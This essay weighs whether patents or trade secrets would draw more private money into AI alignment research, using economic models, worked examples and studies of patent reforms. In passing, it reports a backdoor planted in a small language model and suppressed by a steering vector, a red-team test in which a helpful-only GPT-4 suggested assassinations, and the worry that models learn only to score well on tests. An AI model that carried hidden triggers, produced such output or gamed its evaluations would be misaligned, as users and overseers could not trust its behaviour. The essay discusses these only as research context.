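# Would patents or secrecy bring more private money into AI alignment research?

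## What is the argument for exclusive rights over alignment techniques?

Alignment research aims to make AI systems do what their developers intend, and to check whether they do. The companies that train AI models pay for some of this research, but other companies can easily copy the results. One argument for exclusive rights is that developers would pay for more research if the law or secrecy stopped others from copying the results.

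Suppose a developer is deciding whether to spend $40 million on a better way of stopping its models from deceiving their users. If no other company had the technique, customers would pay the developer an extra $60 million for more honest models. But the technique works on other companies' models too. Once the developer publishes it, three rivals can have it running within months, customers have little reason to pay the first developer more than the others, and the extra $60 million shrinks to $15 million. On these invented figures, the developer turns the project down, even though the technique is worth more to customers than it would cost to develop.

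*Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) defines alignment as the extent to which an AI system acts as its developer intended. An alignment technique is a method for making a system act that way or for checking that it does. One training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and the developer trains the main model to give answers that the second model scores highly. OpenAI trained GPT-4 this way in two rounds, first to be helpful and then to be harmless. Posing as an anti-AI radical, a tester tried the version trained only to be helpful and reported that it had suggested assassinating leaders of the field by name. Mechanistic interpretability is a way of checking alignment. Researchers study a trained network's weights, the numbers set during training,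 to try to work out what procedures the network has learned. This might one day reveal that a model is deceiving its users.

### Costly to produce, cheap to copy

The first developer to find a technique pays for salaries, computing and failed attempts, while later developers can learn it from a published paper. *Position* (Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues, 2025) describes an extreme case. Researchers had planted a back door in a small language model, so that a hidden trigger switched on hazardous behaviour, and had found a "steering vector", an adjustment to the model's internal activity, that suppressed it. They then transferred the vector to two other models, one of a different design, where it cut the trigger's success rate from nearly 100% to less than 5%. That experiment and a similar one cost under $80 each, or perhaps under $80 together, in time on graphics chips. The models were tiny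 compared with commercial ones, so this doesn't show that a large developer could copy any technique at that price, but copying a technique can still cost far less than finding it.

Kenneth Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) gave the classic account of why this gap matters. If passing on information costs nothing, society does best when everyone has it for free, but then the inventor earns nothing from it. Selling it is hard because any buyer can copy it and undercut the inventor. A buyer also cannot tell what the information is worth until she has seen it, and by then she no longer needs to buy it. An inventor could use the information only inside the firm, but using it tends to reveal it, and employees who know it move to other firms.

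In economics, appropriability is the share of an invention's value that its inventor can capture as profit. Arrow thought that the law could raise this share but could never let inventors capture nearly all of the value. In his example, tests show that a metal resists heat. A law might make people pay to use the metal for that purpose. But if a second inventor hears of the result, tests related metals and finds a better one, she has also used the first discovery, and so has everyone who benefits from hers. No workable patent law could charge all of them.

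Low appropriability was one of three reasons why Arrow expected private firms to do too little research. The second was that information costs the same to produce however many people use it, so any price above the cost of passing it on turns away some users and leaves demand too low. The third was risk. Firms cannot sensibly insure a research project against failure, because insurance would weaken the incentive to succeed. He thought the closest thing to a remedy was a large corporation running many projects, each small relative to its revenue. Some AI developers resemble that corporation, which suggests that leakage to rivals may hold them back more than risk does.

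Arrow expected the shortfall to be worst in basic research, whose results are useful mainly as a starting point for other research. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a paper on insuring AI developers, applies much the same reasoning to AI safety. It concedes that much safety research makes small improvements to established techniques, but argues that we should strongly suspect that exploratory research is undersupplied. This is an inference from theory, and no one has yet measured the undersupply.

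### Patents and trade secrets

An exclusive right is the power to stop others from using a technique. A developer can get one by patenting the technique or by keeping it secret.

A patent is a legal right to stop others from using an invention, given in return for publishing it. Williams (2017) explains in *How Do Patents Affect Research Investments?* that the invention must be new, useful and not obvious, that the applicant must describe it in writing, and that in the United States and most other countries the right lasts 20 years from the filing date. The US patent office publishes most applications 18 months after filing. A trade secret is valuable knowledge that the law protects only while its owner keeps it confidential. It has no fixed term, but it does not protect against a rival who finds the same technique independently.

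A patent publishes a technique but restricts its use, while secrecy withholds both the knowledge and the use. For alignment, this seems to favour patents, since other researchers could at least read about a patented technique, criticise it and look for a better one. It is less clear how much they would learn, as critics complain that real patents contain little technical information. Williams cites a survey of nanotechnology researchers in which 64% had read patents and 70% of those had used them as a source of technical information, which is a little under half of all respondents. Some firms also say in surveys that they leave inventions unpatented because they would have to publish them.

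Developers can also publish their techniques and claim no rights over them. *Who owns AI* (2020) found that leading developers often collected patents while sharing research with the open-source community.

Both kinds of exclusive right may lead to more inventions, but they restrict the use of each one. This is the incentive–diffusion tradeoff. Arrow argued that to the extent that an inventor succeeds in turning information into property, people use the information too little. In the example above, an exclusive right would make the $40 million project worth funding, but three other developers would keep selling models that deceive their users more often than they would with the technique.

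The owner of a technique could charge others for permission to use it, which in theory softens the tradeoff a good deal. If an invention lowers the cost of making a product from *c* to *c′*, in an industry where competition holds the price at *c*, the inventor can charge every firm a royalty of up to *c* − *c′* on each unit. Firms will not pay more than that, because they can return to the old method. At the maximum royalty, the whole industry can use the invention, the price to consumers does not rise, and the inventor collects the full saving. However, Arrow (2012), in *The Economics of Inventive Activity over Fifty Years*, had the impression that licensing brings inventors only minor revenue, and listed the reason among the things economists did not know. A developer might also let others use a patented technique for free, if it could profit some other way.

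### The argument in five premises

With these pieces in place, the argument for exclusive rights runs as follows. Each premise comes with the later question that tests it.

1. When a developer pays for an alignment technique, much of the return leaks to rivals who copy it. This assumes that there is a return to begin with: *Who would pay for an exclusive alignment technique?*
2. The leak holds down what developers spend on alignment research. If so, some period without copying should turn rejected projects into funded ones: *How long must exclusivity last to make a project worth funding?*
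3. Patents or secrecy would stop the leak. *Can developers obtain and enforce exclusive rights over alignment techniques?*
4. Developers would therefore spend more. *Has stronger protection raised research spending in other industries?*
5. The extra research would be worth more than the use that exclusive rights prevent. *What is lost when other developers cannot use a technique?* and *What happened when safety inventions were patented?* both bear on this. *Can a technique be patented, licensed freely and still pay its inventor?* concerns a way of avoiding the loss.

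Arrow supports only the first two premises of the argument, as claims about invention in general. He doubted the third, and concluded that the best allocation of resources would require government, or some other body not governed by profit and loss, to finance research.

Even with complete exclusivity, a developer could spend too little on safety because its customers keep part of the benefit. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a single AI provider that sells access to several competing firms and bargains with each over the fee. The provider can train its AI to cause fewer accidents, such as toxic replies or unqualified legal advice. It has no rivals that could copy its work, yet it may still invest less in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. The model leaves out catastrophic risks.

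### The case for letting every developer use them

The opposing position starts from the premise that any developer's AI system might cause a disaster. If so, an alignment technique protects people only to the extent that developers use it, because a safer model at one company does not prevent an accident at another.

*Private Capabilities, Public Alignment*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that governments should publish alignment techniques. If the United States found a better way to detect deceptive outputs and classified it, its adversaries would keep using less safe systems, and the risk of one of them losing control of an AI would not fall. Publishing the method would make those systems safer, and the United States would keep its lead in building powerful models. The same reasoning applies to companies.

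A model by the economist Li Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, helps to show how much sharing an alignment technique might reduce risk. Three developers race to build very powerful AI, each contributes a third of the total hazard, and a catastrophe at any one of them destroys what all three stood to gain. The probability of catastrophe is 1 − *e*<sup>−*H*</sup>, where *H* is the average of the three developers' cumulative hazards. Gan's main scenario puts this probability at 75%, a figure borrowed from another group's worked example and not an estimate of the real risk. Gan does not study shared techniques, but we can use the formula to consider one that halves the hazard of any developer that uses it. The probability falls from 75% to about 69% if one developer keeps the technique to itself, and to 50% if all three use it.

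That calculation holds the speed of the race fixed, which makes the case for sharing look stronger than it is. In Gan's model, developers go faster when they feel safer. When safety research becomes 25% more productive everywhere, the probability of catastrophe would drop to 63% if developers kept to their old speed. Because they speed up, it drops only to 66%, which is still most of the reduction.

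Those who favour sharing can accept that private developers spend too little on alignment and still reject exclusive rights. Many harms from AI fall on people who are neither developers nor customers, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives as a reason companies may lack enough incentive to reduce them. An exclusive right does not make a developer pay for those harms. Other ways of funding research leave everyone free to use the results. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) proposes rewards of millions or billions of dollars for major safety breakthroughs, to make safety progress as lucrative as capability progress. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) would have the leading developers work on safety research together.

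There are signs of movement in that direction. In September 2026, OpenAI's head of global affairs disclosed that the company had been working on safety with Google DeepMind and Anthropic for several weeks (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*). The three also plan to form their own safety standards body, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, though sharing a standard is much less than sharing techniques.

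Computer security companies have long argued that disclosure would weaken the incentive to innovate. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) observes that transparency grew anyway and does not appear to have crippled the industry. This is some evidence that openness would not discourage alignment research, but the security industry may still have done less research than it would have with less disclosure.

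Some techniques are also safer unpublished. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) gives the example of certain defences against deliberate attack, which adversaries could study to find ways around them. This is a reason to share such work privately among developers, but not for one developer to keep it from the rest.

The two sides disagree most about whether alignment techniques benefit a business. The LessWrong essay claims that they give no competitive advantage, so a company loses nothing by publishing them. If so, exclusive rights to them would also be worthless and would not attract any spending. But the essay admits that RLHF improves capability as well as alignment, and Guest and colleagues point out that developers already have strong incentives to fund work that makes their products more useful. Exclusive rights would then be most profitable for the techniques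 that least need the extra incentive. The argument for exclusive rights is strongest for techniques between these two extremes, which customers would pay for but developers would not fund if rivals could copy them.

Nobody knows how many such techniques there are, and no study has measured the effect of exclusive rights on alignment spending. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) noted that there were no direct studies of safety investment in the AI market, and the papers by Gan and Tsoy, both from autumn 2026, are theoretical models with no spending data. The evidence is therefore indirect and comes largely from other industries, where the effect of patents is disputed. Williams quotes one recent review that finds no empirical evidence that patents increase innovation and another that finds the weight of the evidence in their favour. Looking back in 2012, Arrow suspected that patents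 matter only for a limited range of products such as pharmaceuticals, and asked whether there was really no way to measure their effect on invention.

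## How long must exclusivity last to make a project worth funding?

Copying cuts what a developer can earn from an alignment technique, so the developer has to keep rivals out, but only until it has earned back the cost of the research. That might take three months or ten years, depending on how much the research costs, how likely it is to succeed and how much extra customers will pay for the result.

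### The investment condition

The economist William Nordhaus worked through this problem in a 1969 book, which to Williams's knowledge contains the first formal model of how long a patent should last. In Nordhaus's version, a firm decides how much to spend on lowering its production costs. Budish, Roin and Williams (2016), in *Patents and Research Investments*, turned this into a choice among possible projects. A firm takes on a project if

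*p* × min(*t*, *T*) × *π* ≥ *c*

where

- *c* is the cost of the research, which the firm pays once, at the start;
- *p* is the chance that the research succeeds;
- *π* is the profit that the technique brings in each year while no other firm can use it;
- *T* is the technique's useful life, the number of years before something better replaces it;
- *t* is the number of years for which the firm can keep others from using it.

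In the original model, *t* is the length of a patent. For an AI developer, it could also be how long a secret lasts, or how long rivals need to copy a published method.

The technique's exclusive life, the time during which only the developer can profit from it, is min(*t*, *T*), the smaller of the two numbers. Once nobody wants the technique, the developer earns nothing from it, even if the right is still in force. The developer also earns nothing once the right ends, even if the technique is still useful, because the model assumes that rivals then enter freely and the profit drops to zero.

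That last assumption is harsh, because a developer that was first with a technique may keep some customers after others copy it, and would then need less exclusivity than the model implies. For simplicity, the model also assumes that the research takes no time and that yearly profits grow just fast enough to cancel out the firm's preference for having money sooner. Neither simplification matters much over a few years.

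In this model, the only benefit of a longer right is that it funds projects that would otherwise fall just short of covering their costs. The number of such projects is the hardest thing in the model to measure, because it means counting inventions that nobody made (*Has stronger protection raised research spending in other industries?* covers the attempts). The drawback is that a longer right also restricts, for longer, inventions that firms would have made anyway. The best length is the one at which a further extension would add as much harm as benefit.

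### A worked example

This example uses invented figures. A developer has an idea for detecting when a model is deceiving its users. The research would cost $40 million and has a one in four chance of working. If it works, the technique will bring in $60 million a year for as long as the developer has it to itself, and a better technique will replace it after three years.

Each year of exclusivity is therefore worth 0.25 × $60 million, or $15 million, when the developer has to decide. The developer needs two years and eight months of exclusivity to cover $40 million.

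Without any exclusive right, the developer has only its head start. If rivals take six months to copy the technique, the head start is worth $7.5 million and the developer turns the project down. If it can keep the technique secret for the full three years, the project is worth $45 million and goes ahead. The margin is small, since the project is worth funding only if the secret holds for at least 32 of the 36 months.

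Now suppose that the developer applies for a patent on the day it finds the technique, and the patent office takes two and a half years to grant it (*Can developers obtain and enforce exclusive rights over alignment techniques?* covers actual grant times). The developer has the technique to itself for the first six months. Rivals then use it too for two years, until the patent lets the developer exclude them for the last six months before the technique becomes obsolete. That makes one year of exclusivity, worth $15 million, so the developer still turns the project down, even though the patent has 17 years left to run when the technique becomes obsolete. The developer would fund the project only if the office granted the patent within ten months.

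A project with the same prospects that costs only $5 million is worth doing for the head start alone, which brings the developer an expected $7.5 million. Keeping the technique secret for three years raises that to $45 million, but the public gets no technique that it would not have had anyway, and other developers wait another two and a half years to use this one.

The yearly profit matters even more. If customers will pay only an extra $5 million a year for a model that deceives them less, three years of perfect secrecy are worth an expected $3.75 million, against a cost of $40 million. Even if the research were certain to succeed, the developer would earn only $15 million. A public benefit of a billion dollars a year would not change the answer, because the condition does not include it. *Who would pay for an exclusive alignment technique?* covers how often alignment research is in this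 position.

The table gives the expected income in each case, and whether the developer goes ahead.

| Protection | Exclusive life | Costs $40m, earns $60m a year | Costs $5m, earns $60m a year | Costs $40m, earns $5m a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head start only | 6 months | $7.5m, no | $7.5m, yes | $0.6m, no |
| Patent after 2.5 years | 12 months | $15m, no | $15m, yes | $1.3m, no |
| Secret that holds | 36 months | $45m, yes | $45m, yes | $3.8m, no |

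Longer exclusivity changes the funding decision for only the first of the three projects. Whether it is a good idea overall depends on the ratio of projects like the first to projects like the second.

As a rough illustration, suppose a successful technique is worth $150 million a year to society when every developer can use it, and $100 million when only one can. Extending exclusivity from a six-month head start to a three-year secret gets the first project funded. Its expected value to society is 0.25 × 3 × $100 million, less the $40 million cost, which leaves $35 million. But society loses 0.25 × 2.5 × $50 million, or about $31 million, on the second project, because other developers must wait another two and a half years to use the technique. Society therefore gains slightly if there is one project of each kind, but loses if there are two of the second kind for every one of the first.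 If free use were worth $250 million a year, society would lose about $94 million on a single project of the second kind, far more than the first project adds.

Budish and colleagues give two examples of how the best patent length might differ between fields. Firms may capture only a small part of the value of preventing disease, in which case the prevention research they narrowly reject is especially valuable to society, and longer patents for it make sense. Longer patents make less sense for software if firms would write most of it without patents, because they would then mainly restrict software that would exist anyway.

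Alignment research resembles both, since much of its benefit goes to outsiders and some of its techniques are software that developers want anyway. But I think the comparison with disease prevention gives only limited support to the argument for exclusive rights. It supports a longer right only for projects that would be funded because of it, and a technique that mainly benefits outsiders may have too low a *π* to be funded even then.

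### Why a 20-year patent may be worth only months

Companies usually apply for drug patents before they start clinical trials, so part of the 20-year term has often passed by the time they can sell the drug. A patent on an AI technique may instead be useless in its later years, because the technique becomes obsolete long before the patent expires. In the example above, extending the patent from 20 years to 40 would have no effect, good or bad, because nobody would want the technique by then.

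*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) indirectly measures how quickly AI methods become obsolete. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 test scores to place 179 models on a single scale of capability. To estimate how much capability extra computing adds, they compared models within families that a single developer had trained in the same way but with different amounts of computing. The best new models improved by more than their extra computing could explain, and Ho and colleagues attributed the rest to better methods. On their central estimate, the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls about sixfold each year.

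At that rate, the field's overall progress would, within five months, save as much computing as a method that halves the amount needed for training. After three years, a developer would need less than one two-hundredth of the original computing to reach the same capability. The estimate is very uncertain, however. It rests on three families of models from one company, Meta, and ranges from no improvement to a fiftyfold improvement a year.

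This is only a proxy for how fast alignment techniques age, because it measures the resources developers need to make models capable, not how reliably they can make them behave. Developers also often use old and new methods together, so fast progress doesn't mean that each new method replaces the last. RLHF, for example, stayed in use through several generations of models. If a technique lasts, a patent on it is worth much more. If the technique in the example stayed useful for four years and eight months instead of three years, the slow patent would bring in just enough to cover the $40 million.

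In the same data, Ho and colleagues found that the ten best models, which came from several companies, were within about 0.2 units of each other on the study's scale, while the frontier was advancing by 0.55 units a year. They concluded that the leading companies were probably only a few months apart. A company that is a few months behind overall might still take longer to copy a particular technique, especially a secret one, but six months is not an absurd guess for the head start.

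### When AI agents do the research

The cost of research has been treated as fixed so far, but it may change because AI developers now hand much of their research to agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. In *Research acceleration* (2026), a report from November, OpenAI estimated that its agents completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. The mix of tasks had also changed, as The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes, so part of the rise may have come from researchers getting better at choosing what to delegate. The agents' abilities are also uneven. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that they failed about three quarters of complex coding tasks involving inference, the running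 of finished models.

Agents can already do some alignment research cheaply. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had agents look for training methods to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and giving in to users who are wrong. Running an agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, while the human researchers in the study earned $150 an hour. Humans proposed ideas for seven of the ten problems, and the agents found something better for all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents, because they could test and revise their methods while the humans could not, and because their best result was chosen from roughly 150. Still, it suggests that searching for such techniques no longer costs much.

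Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, spent about $18,000 on the harder problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. A perfect score of 1 would mean the strong model did as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Two of the researchers reached 0.23 after a week of tuning existing methods, while nine AI agents reached 0.97 in five days. But when the researchers tried one of the agents' best methods on a production model, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise. Finding a technique that works in a small experiment is therefore only part of *c*.

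The rest of the cost may fall much more slowly. In September, OpenAI's earlier *Research acceleration* report (2026) predicted that the tasks hardest to automate would take up more of researchers' effort and become the bottleneck, and that computing might also limit research more. In alignment, many of these tasks require judgement. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) expects that in the early stages of automation, people will still decide whether a result will hold outside the experiment, and whether a model has improved or has only learned to score well on the test.

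Suppose agents can do half of the work in the $40 million project for a tenth of the price. The project would then cost $22 million, and the developer would need about 18 months of exclusivity instead of 32. If agents could do all of the work at that price, the project would cost $4 million and the six-month head start would be enough. The developer would then fund the project without an exclusive right, and granting one would only keep others from using the technique.

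But cheaper research also makes secrets last for less time, because rivals have agents too and secrecy does not stop them from inventing the technique independently. If rivals reinvent it after a year, the secret is worth $15 million, and the developer turns down even the $22 million version of the project. A patent does stop independent inventors, so patents become more attractive relative to secrecy as reinvention speeds up, provided the patent is granted while the technique still matters.

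There is thin evidence that agents can reinvent things. *FIRE-Bench* (2026) tested whether agents could rediscover published research findings. Of the agents compared on cost, all of which used models that are now well out of date, the best scored about 47 out of 100 and cost less than $13 to run. Wen and colleagues found that agents tend to settle on the same few ideas unless someone assigns them different directions. If this also happens when rival companies use similar agents on the same problem, the companies may well arrive at the same technique. However, the agents in that experiment could read each other's results, which competitors' agents could not do.

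Faster research may also shorten the useful life of techniques. The evaluation group METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate, and thought AI assistance probably explained most of the speed-up. This was not a controlled experiment, and The Rundown AI reports that Anthropic redacted much of the evidence METR found most informative. But if techniques became obsolete 1.9 times as fast, the one in the example would last 19 months instead of three years. Even a perfect secret would then be worth only about $24 million, and a patent granted after two and a half years would come after the technique was obsolete.

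Whether AI agents make exclusivity more or less necessary depends on whether they reduce the cost of research faster than the time rivals need to catch up. For techniques that a computer can score automatically, both may fall very fast, and projects could become cheap enough to fund on a short head start. Research that depends on human judgement will probably stay expensive, but it will also stay hard to reinvent. A secret method for testing whether a model will keep behaving well outside the laboratory might keep its developer ahead of rivals for years, and the developer might need all of those years to recover the cost.

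## Has stronger protection raised research spending in other industries?

Economists can't directly observe how much more research a company would have done if it had been safer from copying. They have tried to estimate this by asking firms and by checking whether research changed after protection became stronger or weaker. Their results test the fourth premise of the argument, that developers who can keep rivals out will spend more. The clearest support comes from the drug industry, but the studies that report the largest effects are the hardest to interpret.

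### Mansfield's survey

In a survey published in 1986, the economist Edwin Mansfield asked 100 US firms, picked at random from twelve industries, what share of their inventions from 1981 to 1983 they would not have developed if they had been unable to get patents. All but four responded. According to Williams, who reviews the survey, firms judged patents essential to 30% or more of their inventions in only two industries, chemicals and pharmaceuticals. In seven of the twelve, patents mattered little, either for developing inventions or for bringing them to market.

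A later survey suggests that patents work better for chemicals perhaps because molecules are distinct from one another. It is fairly clear what a patent on a molecule covers and whether a rival is selling that molecule. It is less clear what a patent on a method for training a model covers. If a rival rewards honest answers in a slightly different way, a court may struggle to decide whether the rival is using the patented method.

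The main weakness of Mansfield's survey is that managers were answering a hypothetical question. They could only guess what their firms would have done under a different law, and those whose firms depended on patents had some reason to call them essential. Their answers do fit how firms behaved, since industries that rated patents as more important also patented a larger share of their patentable inventions. But the survey predates software patents, as Budish and colleagues point out. The closest industry to software among their examples is electrical equipment, where firms said they would have developed a larger share of their products without patents than drug companies said they would.

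### When governments strengthened patents

Changes in the law let economists look at what firms did instead of what they said. In 1988, Japan began to let applicants put several claims, or statements of what the patent covers, in one patent. Patent experts thought this broadened protection. In the first study of its kind that Williams knows of, Mariko Sakakibara and Lee Branstetter checked whether firms had noticed the reform and whether they did more research because of it.

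Firms responded to the 1988 reform at once by including more claims in each application. But Sakakibara and Branstetter found little sign that it raised research spending at about 300 publicly traded Japanese manufacturers. Spending had been rising before 1988 and continued along much the same path. The main weakness of this evidence is that the reform bundled several legal changes together, and it is hard to say how much more a typical patent was worth afterwards. If it was worth only slightly more, a small rise in research spending could easily go undetected against the existing trend.

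Josh Lerner studied major changes in patent policy in 60 countries over 150 years. Nobody has records of research budgets going back that far, so he instead counted the patents that foreigners filed in Great Britain, where patent law had been fairly stable. If Japan lengthens its patents, a Japanese firm has more reason to patent its existing inventions in Japan, but no new reason to patent them in Britain. A rise in Japanese filings in Britain would therefore suggest that Japanese firms were inventing more.

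Lerner found that after countries strengthened their patent laws, their inventors' patent filings in Britain stayed flat or fell, as did their filings at home. He admitted that the result was puzzling, since economists expect incentives to affect behaviour. His measure based on British filings misses any invention that was not worth patenting there.

Yi Qian studied 26 countries that passed drug patent laws between 1978 and 2002 and, according to Budish and colleagues, found no measurable increase in research by the countries' own firms. This result is in some ways more surprising, because drugs are where Mansfield's firms said they needed patents most.

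### Williams's reply

Williams argues that these studies could not have detected an effect of patents on research even if there were one, because firms develop technologies for a world market and one country's law changes only a small part of what they can earn. She therefore does not conclude from the studies that patents fail to encourage research.

Suppose a drug company makes 5% of its sales at home and 95% abroad, and patents last 17 years everywhere. Its home country then lengthens them to 20 years. If sales are the same every year, the company's protected sales rise by less than 1%. Even if research spending rose in proportion, the change would be too small to detect among the other things that move a research budget from year to year.

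A large country's patent law, by contrast, also affects many foreign firms. If the United States lengthened its patents, foreign firms that sell to Americans would benefit too, so comparing them with American firms would miss much of the effect. Governments also often change patent law as part of a trade deal, which may expose domestic firms to new foreign competition at the same time as it improves their patent protection.

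This explains Qian's result well, along with many of the cases in Lerner's data. It works less well for Japan, which was already one of the world's largest economies in 1988. Sakakibara and Branstetter also compared Japanese firms with their own earlier trend, so their comparison holds even if foreign firms benefited too. And the explanation only removes evidence against patents, without showing that they work. Williams studied cancer drugs to look for evidence that they do.

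### Cancer drugs that take longer to test

Drug companies usually apply for patents before clinical trials begin, so each year of trials leaves them one less year of protected sales. Trials generally have to show that patients live longer, which takes more time when the patients would have lived for many years anyway. Drugs for early-stage cancer therefore get fewer years of protected sales than drugs for late-stage cancer, although the law gives both the same patent term.

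Medicine already has a full list of cancers and stages, so Williams and her co-authors Eric Budish and Benjamin Roin could count trials for each group of patients, including groups that companies had neglected. About 12,000 trials were open to patients whose cancer had spread to distant parts of the body, of whom roughly 10% survive for five years. About 10,000 were open to patients whose cancer had spread only nearby, of whom around 50% survive that long, and only about 6,000 were open to patients whose cancer had not spread, of whom about 70% do.

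The three economists tested whether companies neglected early cancers because of long trials or because drugs for them are harder to develop. They looked at blood cancers such as leukaemia, where regulators accept blood cell counts and other quicker evidence in place of survival. Blood cancers with high survival rates did not suffer from the same neglect, as we would expect if long trials were putting companies off.

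Everyone might still have good reason to prefer research that pays off sooner, so the economists compared private trials with publicly funded ones. Both kinds were more common for patients with short survival times, but the difference was much larger for private trials.

They calculated from the comparison with blood cancers that cutting the delay by one year would raise research investment by 7 to 23% (Budish and colleagues give the range as 7 to 24%). This figure includes more than the effect of patents. A company would prefer a shorter trial even without patents, because it costs less and brings in money sooner. The figure measures the effect of a longer patent only if patents are the sole reason companies avoid long trials, which the economists call a very strong assumption. The patent's effect is probably smaller, but the study cannot show by how much.

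### The 1995 change in the American patent term

Until June 1995, an American patent lasted 17 years from the day it was granted. Under a new world trade agreement, the United States switched to 20 years from the day of the application. A patent that took two years to be granted now gave 18 years of protection, one more than before, while one that took five years gave 15, two fewer than before.

Some kinds of application had always taken longer than others, so the same reform affected different technologies differently. Bertolotti (2025), in *Patent Term, Innovation, and the Role of Technology Disclosure Externalities*, used these differences to compare 621 technical fields. On average, patents in a field gained 473 days, but the change ranged from a loss of about a year to a gain of about two and a half years. This design avoids much of Williams's objection to earlier studies because it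 compares technologies instead of countries, and because the American market is large enough to matter to inventors anywhere.

Bertolotti dates the news of the reform to November 1992, when the United States and the European Union settled most of a dispute over farm trade that had held up the wider agreement. At first, the effect was the opposite of the expected result. Over the next two and a half years, patenting grew fastest in the fields most at risk of shorter patent terms. For each extra percentage point in that risk, patents rose by a further 1.4%.

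Bertolotti's explanation is that inventors were hurrying to apply while the old rule still held. They seem to have done real research and not just paperwork. Among 2,410 listed American firms, those with a one-point higher risk of a shorter patent term spent 1.9% more on research in 1993, and the average quality of patents did not fall. This shows that firms care about how long patents last, but the extra spending may largely have been on research they would otherwise have done later.

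If so, patenting in those fields should have dropped once the new rule took effect, but it did not drop for years. Two years after the change, patenting had still risen about 5.9% more for each month by which a field's extension was shorter. Bertolotti attributes this to the earlier rush, which produced inventions that led to others. In support, he found that the surge lasted longer in fields where new patents rely heavily on earlier ones from the same field.

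Bertolotti then adjusted for how much each field had recently been inventing, to isolate the effect of the length of protection itself. With that adjustment, the estimate changed from negative to positive. Each additional month of protection raised patenting by 1.7%, or 20.9% for an additional year, which he calls the direct effect.

The 20.9% figure calls for caution because it depends heavily on the adjustment, and the unadjusted data show the opposite relationship. It also comes from patent counts, not research spending. A longer term makes patenting more attractive relative to secrecy, so firms may apply for more patents without doing more research. Bertolotti's data on research spending help rule this out, but only for the rush before 1995.

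The size of the effect is also surprising. Suppose a patent earns the same profit every year and its owner discounts future money at 10% a year. An eighteenth year of protection then adds only about 2% to the value of a 17-year patent. For that to produce a fifth more inventions, a great many projects would have to be just short of worth doing. The effect would be larger for patents that earn most of their money late, as some drug patents do. But when Bertolotti left out the main chemical fields, the effect was still 1.4% a month.

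The effect of this reform is easy to misjudge. In an earlier study, David Abrams estimated that 114 extra days of protection raised patent filings by 21%, which would mean 66% for a full year. Budish and colleagues doubted this figure because inventors had crowded their applications around the date of the change, and Abrams accepted that this might explain most or all of the increase. Bertolotti adds that Abrams compared filings after the reform with filings just before it, when the rush had already begun.

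### Small firms and large firms

Average effects may hide differences between firms. A large company can often profit from a discovery without a patent, because it already has the factories, sales staff and customers to exploit it first. A small company without these may depend on the patent.

In *(When) Does Patent Protection Spur Cumulative Research Within Firms?*, Arora, Belenzon and colleagues (2021) studied listed companies that did scientific research between 1990 and 2015. They looked for patents that had lost some of their protection for reasons outside the company's control, then checked how often the company's later work cited the scientific article connected with each patent. Citations fell after the patent weakened, which suggests that the company was building less on its own discovery. The fall was larger at smaller firms, and in industries where firms seldom trade patents.

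This kind of research is relevant to alignment, much of which is also scientific work inside companies, where one result leads to the next. However, citations can drop without a drop in spending, because a company that abandons one line of research may move the same scientists to another. The study is therefore better evidence that patents affect which research a firm does than how much it does.

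*Property Rights, Firm Size and Investments in Innovation* (Driver, 2025) also found a difference by firm size. It studied the America Invents Act, a 2011 law that gave priority to the first inventor to file and created new ways to challenge patents after they were granted. The data came from the US Census Bureau, which legally requires firms to answer, so they cover many firms missing from stock-market records. Among firms that said patents were important to their business, small ones cut their investment in innovation after the Act and large ones increased it.

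Driver's result is hard to count for or against stronger patents, because the Act changed so many things at once and may have strengthened the position of large firms while weakening that of small ones. If it did, the result agrees with that of Arora and colleagues for small firms, but a single figure for the effect of "stronger patents" may average gains at some firms with losses at others.

The leading AI developers resemble the large firms in these studies because they have their own models to use a technique in and their own customers to sell it to. A start-up that sells only a test for deceptive models is more like the small firms, and a patent might make more difference to its research budget. Patents would probably have less effect on most of what developers themselves spend on alignment.

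### Stronger protection for secrets

Firms in many industries rate secrecy above patents for protecting inventions, so the evidence on secrecy may matter more for alignment. Much of that evidence comes from studies of the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, a model law that defines a trade secret and sets out what an owner can do when someone steals one. American states began adopting it one by one in 1981, and 47 had done so by 2013.

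Png (2017), in *Law and Innovation*, built an index of how well each state protected trade secrets and compared it with companies' research spending from 1979 to 1998. Where a state adopted a trade secrets law, the average drug company spent 3.2% more on research, and the average maker of computers and office equipment spent 3.1% more. Png found no significant change among makers of soap and cleaning products or of industrial machinery. The increase was concentrated in larger companies and high-technology industries.

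The effects are modest, but this study is probably the closest to AI of those so far, because it measures research spending directly and includes the computer industry. Its main weakness is that states chose when to adopt the law, and those where companies were already expanding their research might have adopted it sooner. In a companion paper, *Secrecy and Patents*, Png addressed this problem using states' adoption of three other model laws from around the same time. He reasoned that some states adopt model laws readily, for reasons that have little to do with research, and used that readiness to isolate the effect of the trade secrets law.

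The companion paper found that manufacturers were taking out 38.6% fewer patents one year after the trade secrets law. Png's other paper shows research spending holding steady or rising, so firms were evidently keeping secret many inventions that they would once have patented.

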